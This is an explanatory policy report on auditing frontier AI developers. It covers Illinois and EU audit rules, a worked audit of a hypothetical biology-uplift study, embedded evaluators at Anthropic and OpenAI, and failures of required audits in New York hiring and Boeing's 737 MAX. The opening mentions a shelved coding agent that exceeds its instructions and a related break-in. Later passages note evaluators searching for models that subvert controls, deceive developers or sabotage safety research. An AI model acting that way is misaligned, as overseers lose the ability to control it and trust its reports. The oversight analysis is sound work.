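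The shelved model may also have been useful inside OpenAI, because a coding agent can save engineers a lot of time even if it sometimes exceeds its instructions. If staff kept using it, California was entitled to a confidential summary of any assessment OpenAI made of the catastrophic risk from internal use. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could have stopped this use, but only if the Secretary of Commerce knew about the problem and judged that a catastrophe was imminent. No state law on release would have prevented OpenAI from using the model to help build its next one, even if OpenAI considered the model unfit to sell.

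## Auditing the steps

Most of what a government knows about how a company trained, tested and released a model comes from the company. In an audit, someone independent checks whether the company carried out a step to a stated standard. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern auditing to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited accounts. Factories later began to have safety audits, which compare a business's practices with its own claims and with the law.

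### What makes a step auditable

Auditing a step in AI development needs a record, a standard to compare it with, an independent person with access, and a consequence for failure. A restaurant's fridge is easy to audit because all four exist. Staff write down its temperature twice a day, food rules set a maximum, an inspector can check both the log and the thermometer, and the authorities can close a kitchen that fails.

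Developers keep many records for their own use, but not always the ones an auditor needs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that people in the industry often regard documenting their data as slow and optional, because they work on several projects at once and the field moves quickly. Healthcare has much clearer rules about what to document.

The lack of an agreed auditing standard is a bigger gap. Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has yet agreed on any for frontier AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes one possible method, with interview questions for everyone from executives to users and a grid for grading each stage of a project against good practice. The team tried it on a company's tool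 for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing aid, then interviewed six experts. They found problems particular to each tool. But neither tool was much like a frontier model, and the team didn't try to show that projects with better grades go on to cause less harm.

According to Mökander, safety auditors often struggle to get the evidence they need because access usually depends on the company's cooperation. Adverse findings can lead to a fine, a delayed release or bad publicity. Without such a consequence, the company can carry on as before.

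### One claim, from record to finding

Suppose Fenmoor releases a model on 28 March and writes in its system card, "We tested for help with biological weapons before release." In its safety framework, the company promises a controlled study of the version it intends to release. The following year, an auditor checks whether Fenmoor kept that promise.

She starts with the log, which shows that the study ran from 2 to 20 March. Fenmoor could have altered the log, so she also looks at the laboratory's invoices and talks to some of the students who took part. Then she compares the model fingerprint in the log with the released model's. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a model's weights, and changing even one weight changes the code. The two don't match. Fenmoor's engineers explain that they gave the model a few more days of reinforcement learning after the study, to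 make it more polite. The claim on the system card is therefore true of a slightly different model from the one Fenmoor released.

Next she reads the results. Twenty biology students tried to grow a harmless virus with the model's help, and 20 others tried with a search engine. Nine succeeded with the model and six without it, and Fenmoor reported no statistically significant difference. Its arithmetic is right. The success rates were 45 and 30 percent, so the gap is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

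√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.15, or 15 points.

The 95 percent interval runs from about −15 to +45 points, so the model might not help, or might more than double a novice's chance of success. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many students.

| What the auditor asks | Her evidence | Her finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the study take place? | Log, invoices, interviews | Yes |
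| Did it use the released model? | Fingerprints of the weights | No, an earlier version |
| Did Fenmoor report the results correctly? | The students' records | Yes |
| Could the study have detected a serious danger? | Its design and size | Only a very large one |

A patient person with no scientific training could answer most of these questions, but only an auditor who knows enough to have designed the study herself could answer the last one.

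The standard in SB 315 is whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, so the auditor would have to decide whether testing an earlier version was a material deviation from the framework. If it was, she would report it along with Fenmoor's explanation. Fenmoor promised a controlled study and carried one out, so the auditor may criticise the study's size, but the statute doesn't clearly require her to. A legislature could close this gap by requiring auditors to state, for each important test, how large a danger it could have missed.

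Some outside reviewers already judge the quality of risk reports. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also read a private version of the August report before questioning whether the models were still below Anthropic's early warning threshold, a question that checking only whether the report existed would not have raised.

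### What the law lets outsiders see

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including the full versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

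The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

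DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. This is a serious weakness, because the company under audit decides what to remove before officials read the findings. The company has to justify each redaction, but officials can't easily judge the justification without seeing what was removed. Legislators seem to have expected the state to hold full copies sometimes, since the act exempts such copies from freedom-of-information requests. The attorney general could probably obtain one in a lawsuit, but would first need to know of a reason to sue.

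A developer that skips the audit, or breaks its own framework, risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. A bad audit report carries no penalty itself, but it gives evidence to the attorney general, who alone can bring a case.

#### The European Union

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can investigate providers but has no duty to audit them every year. It can demand a provider's documents in full and seek a fine if the response is incomplete or misleading. If the documents don't show whether the provider complied, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an interface like the one customers use, or to the source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk,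 or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The fines are also far larger. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, 3 percent is $1.2 billion, which is 400 times the highest penalty in Illinois. But the Commission's powers are only four months old. A provider that gives it no cause for suspicion may go years without an evaluation, whereas Illinois guarantees a review every year.

American legislators are considering other versions. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit frontier developers and oversee their work. A new Virginia law requires state officials to study a similar scheme.

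### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders access without waiting for 2028. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in came out, both companies promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

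Apollo Research argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. Apollo argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which nobody can learn by testing the weights. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the incident.

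Six METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project.

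| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six staff for four months, looking for models that subvert their controls |
| Who decides on access | Anthropic sets the terms | OpenAI approves the staff and any request for more access | OpenAI limits access and which employees Apollo may freely question |
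| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered | What it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions | The conditions and limitations of its work |

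Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Transluce also has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which gives OpenAI something very close to a veto on that subject. A public report on these terms could not cover a model like the one that led the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the management but is not a regulator.

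The arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a security flaw that engineers haven't fixed. But if the delay lasts until after a model's launch, customers and officials don't get the warning when they most need it.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, so an employee who wants to warn Apollo that a test was rigged would have to do it with the company's knowledge. OpenAI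 replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, but not the promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September.

Redaction matters even when auditors have good access. After Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment of research acceleration, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

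Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, are public officials with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. METR can criticise Anthropic in public, which matters to a company that markets itself on safety, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything. A developer that cared less about its reputation might never let outside reviewers in.

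### When required audits fail

#### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it each year for racial and sex bias, publish the results, and notify applicants.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early test of whether employers obeyed. 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

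These figures don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its software does. Two employers could use the same program and reach different answers because one gives more weight to its scores. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, or might have had an audit and chosen not to publish it because it disliked the result. The researchers could count employers that complied but couldn't identify any that didn't, a situation they call "null compliance".

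The published audits were suspiciously good. Auditors divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so if software passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above that level. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. An employer that doesn't publish an audit faces fines of at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, which may be much less than a discrimination case would cost.

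The city's enforcement was poor too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The city agency in charge had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misdirected 75 percent of them. The agency had not consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

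Null compliance is a smaller danger for frontier AI. Illinois uses training compute and revenue to decide which companies need an audit, which leaves them less room for interpretation, and it will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. But enforcement could easily be poor again, because officials who missed most of the problems in tables of hiring rates would probably do worse with an audit of a frontier laboratory.

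#### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company's employees check its aircraft. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees.

The 737 MAX's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing's original safety analysis assumed movements of up to 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change, and that key FAA engineers hadn't known about it. The software also relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated MCAS on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March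 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had records and the FAA had detailed standards, but the safety analysis described an earlier version of the product, as Fenmoor's study did. Employees who might have objected also had reason to hesitate. A House committee's 2020 report cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

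Delegation doesn't usually lead to crashes. American airlines had an excellent safety record through most of the years in which the FAA relied on it, and the agency could hardly have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but made the FAA approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reason as the FAA, but it would have far less experience judging the results.

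### A complaint under SB 53

California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so outsiders have to work from what a developer publishes. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, did so in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, when it accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

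Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, one level below "Critical". At the "high" level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have those safeguards in place at release.

OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous but said it had explained its meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework's wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me." OpenAI had found through tests and its internal experts that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this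 and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so the public has only an accusation and a denial. An auditor with access could have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place on release day, and whether staff had interpreted the framework this way before that interpretation was needed. Even a good auditor couldn't have determined what an ambiguous promise required. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, which would encourage developers to clarify them before a release.

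Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers. Those light requirements make the dispute a more useful test of the law. If officials can't publicly settle whether a company followed its own plan, they would find stricter duties no easier to enforce.

Other laws may cover some of the same conduct. After an AI security breach, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI saying the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Those laws don't depend on training compute or on what a developer promised in its framework.

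### Making audits harder to fake

Reed and colleagues' complaint about box-ticking applies to auditors as well as developers. According to research on safety audits cited by Mökander, a box-ticking audit can do more harm than no audit because it makes people feel safe.

The auditor's pay is the best place to start. Illinois forbids paying for a favourable result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting factories there hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of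 the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

Illinois could copy much of this, since it already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can test a chimney in an afternoon, but repeating Fenmoor's study would take months. There are also few qualified auditors to assign. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an organisation that relies on two companies' goodwill for access may hesitate to anger either.

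Regulators need staff who can recognise a bad audit. Ten specialists at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year. Split among eight large developers, that is $625,000 each, a very small expense for companies of their size. Recruiting the specialists may be harder than funding their salaries. New York's experience suggests that experts elsewhere in government don't help unless the officials who read the audits are required to consult them.

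Employees can reveal what an auditor doesn't know to ask about, such as a second study that Fenmoor ran and left out of the log. Illinois protects staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the investigation. California has similar protections, but New York's RAISE Act doesn't, according to DLA Piper. Illinois's specific protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a colleague alter a test log would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Employees can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, whose staff will need to know how to handle a report of a falsified biology test.

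Published findings let journalists, rivals and groups like the Midas Project check a developer's claims. But publication can make companies want vague audits. This may have happened in New York, where a frank report could help someone sue. Illinois could reduce this problem by sending the full report to the attorney general and publishing a redacted version with a list, like METR's, of the important evidence it leaves out.
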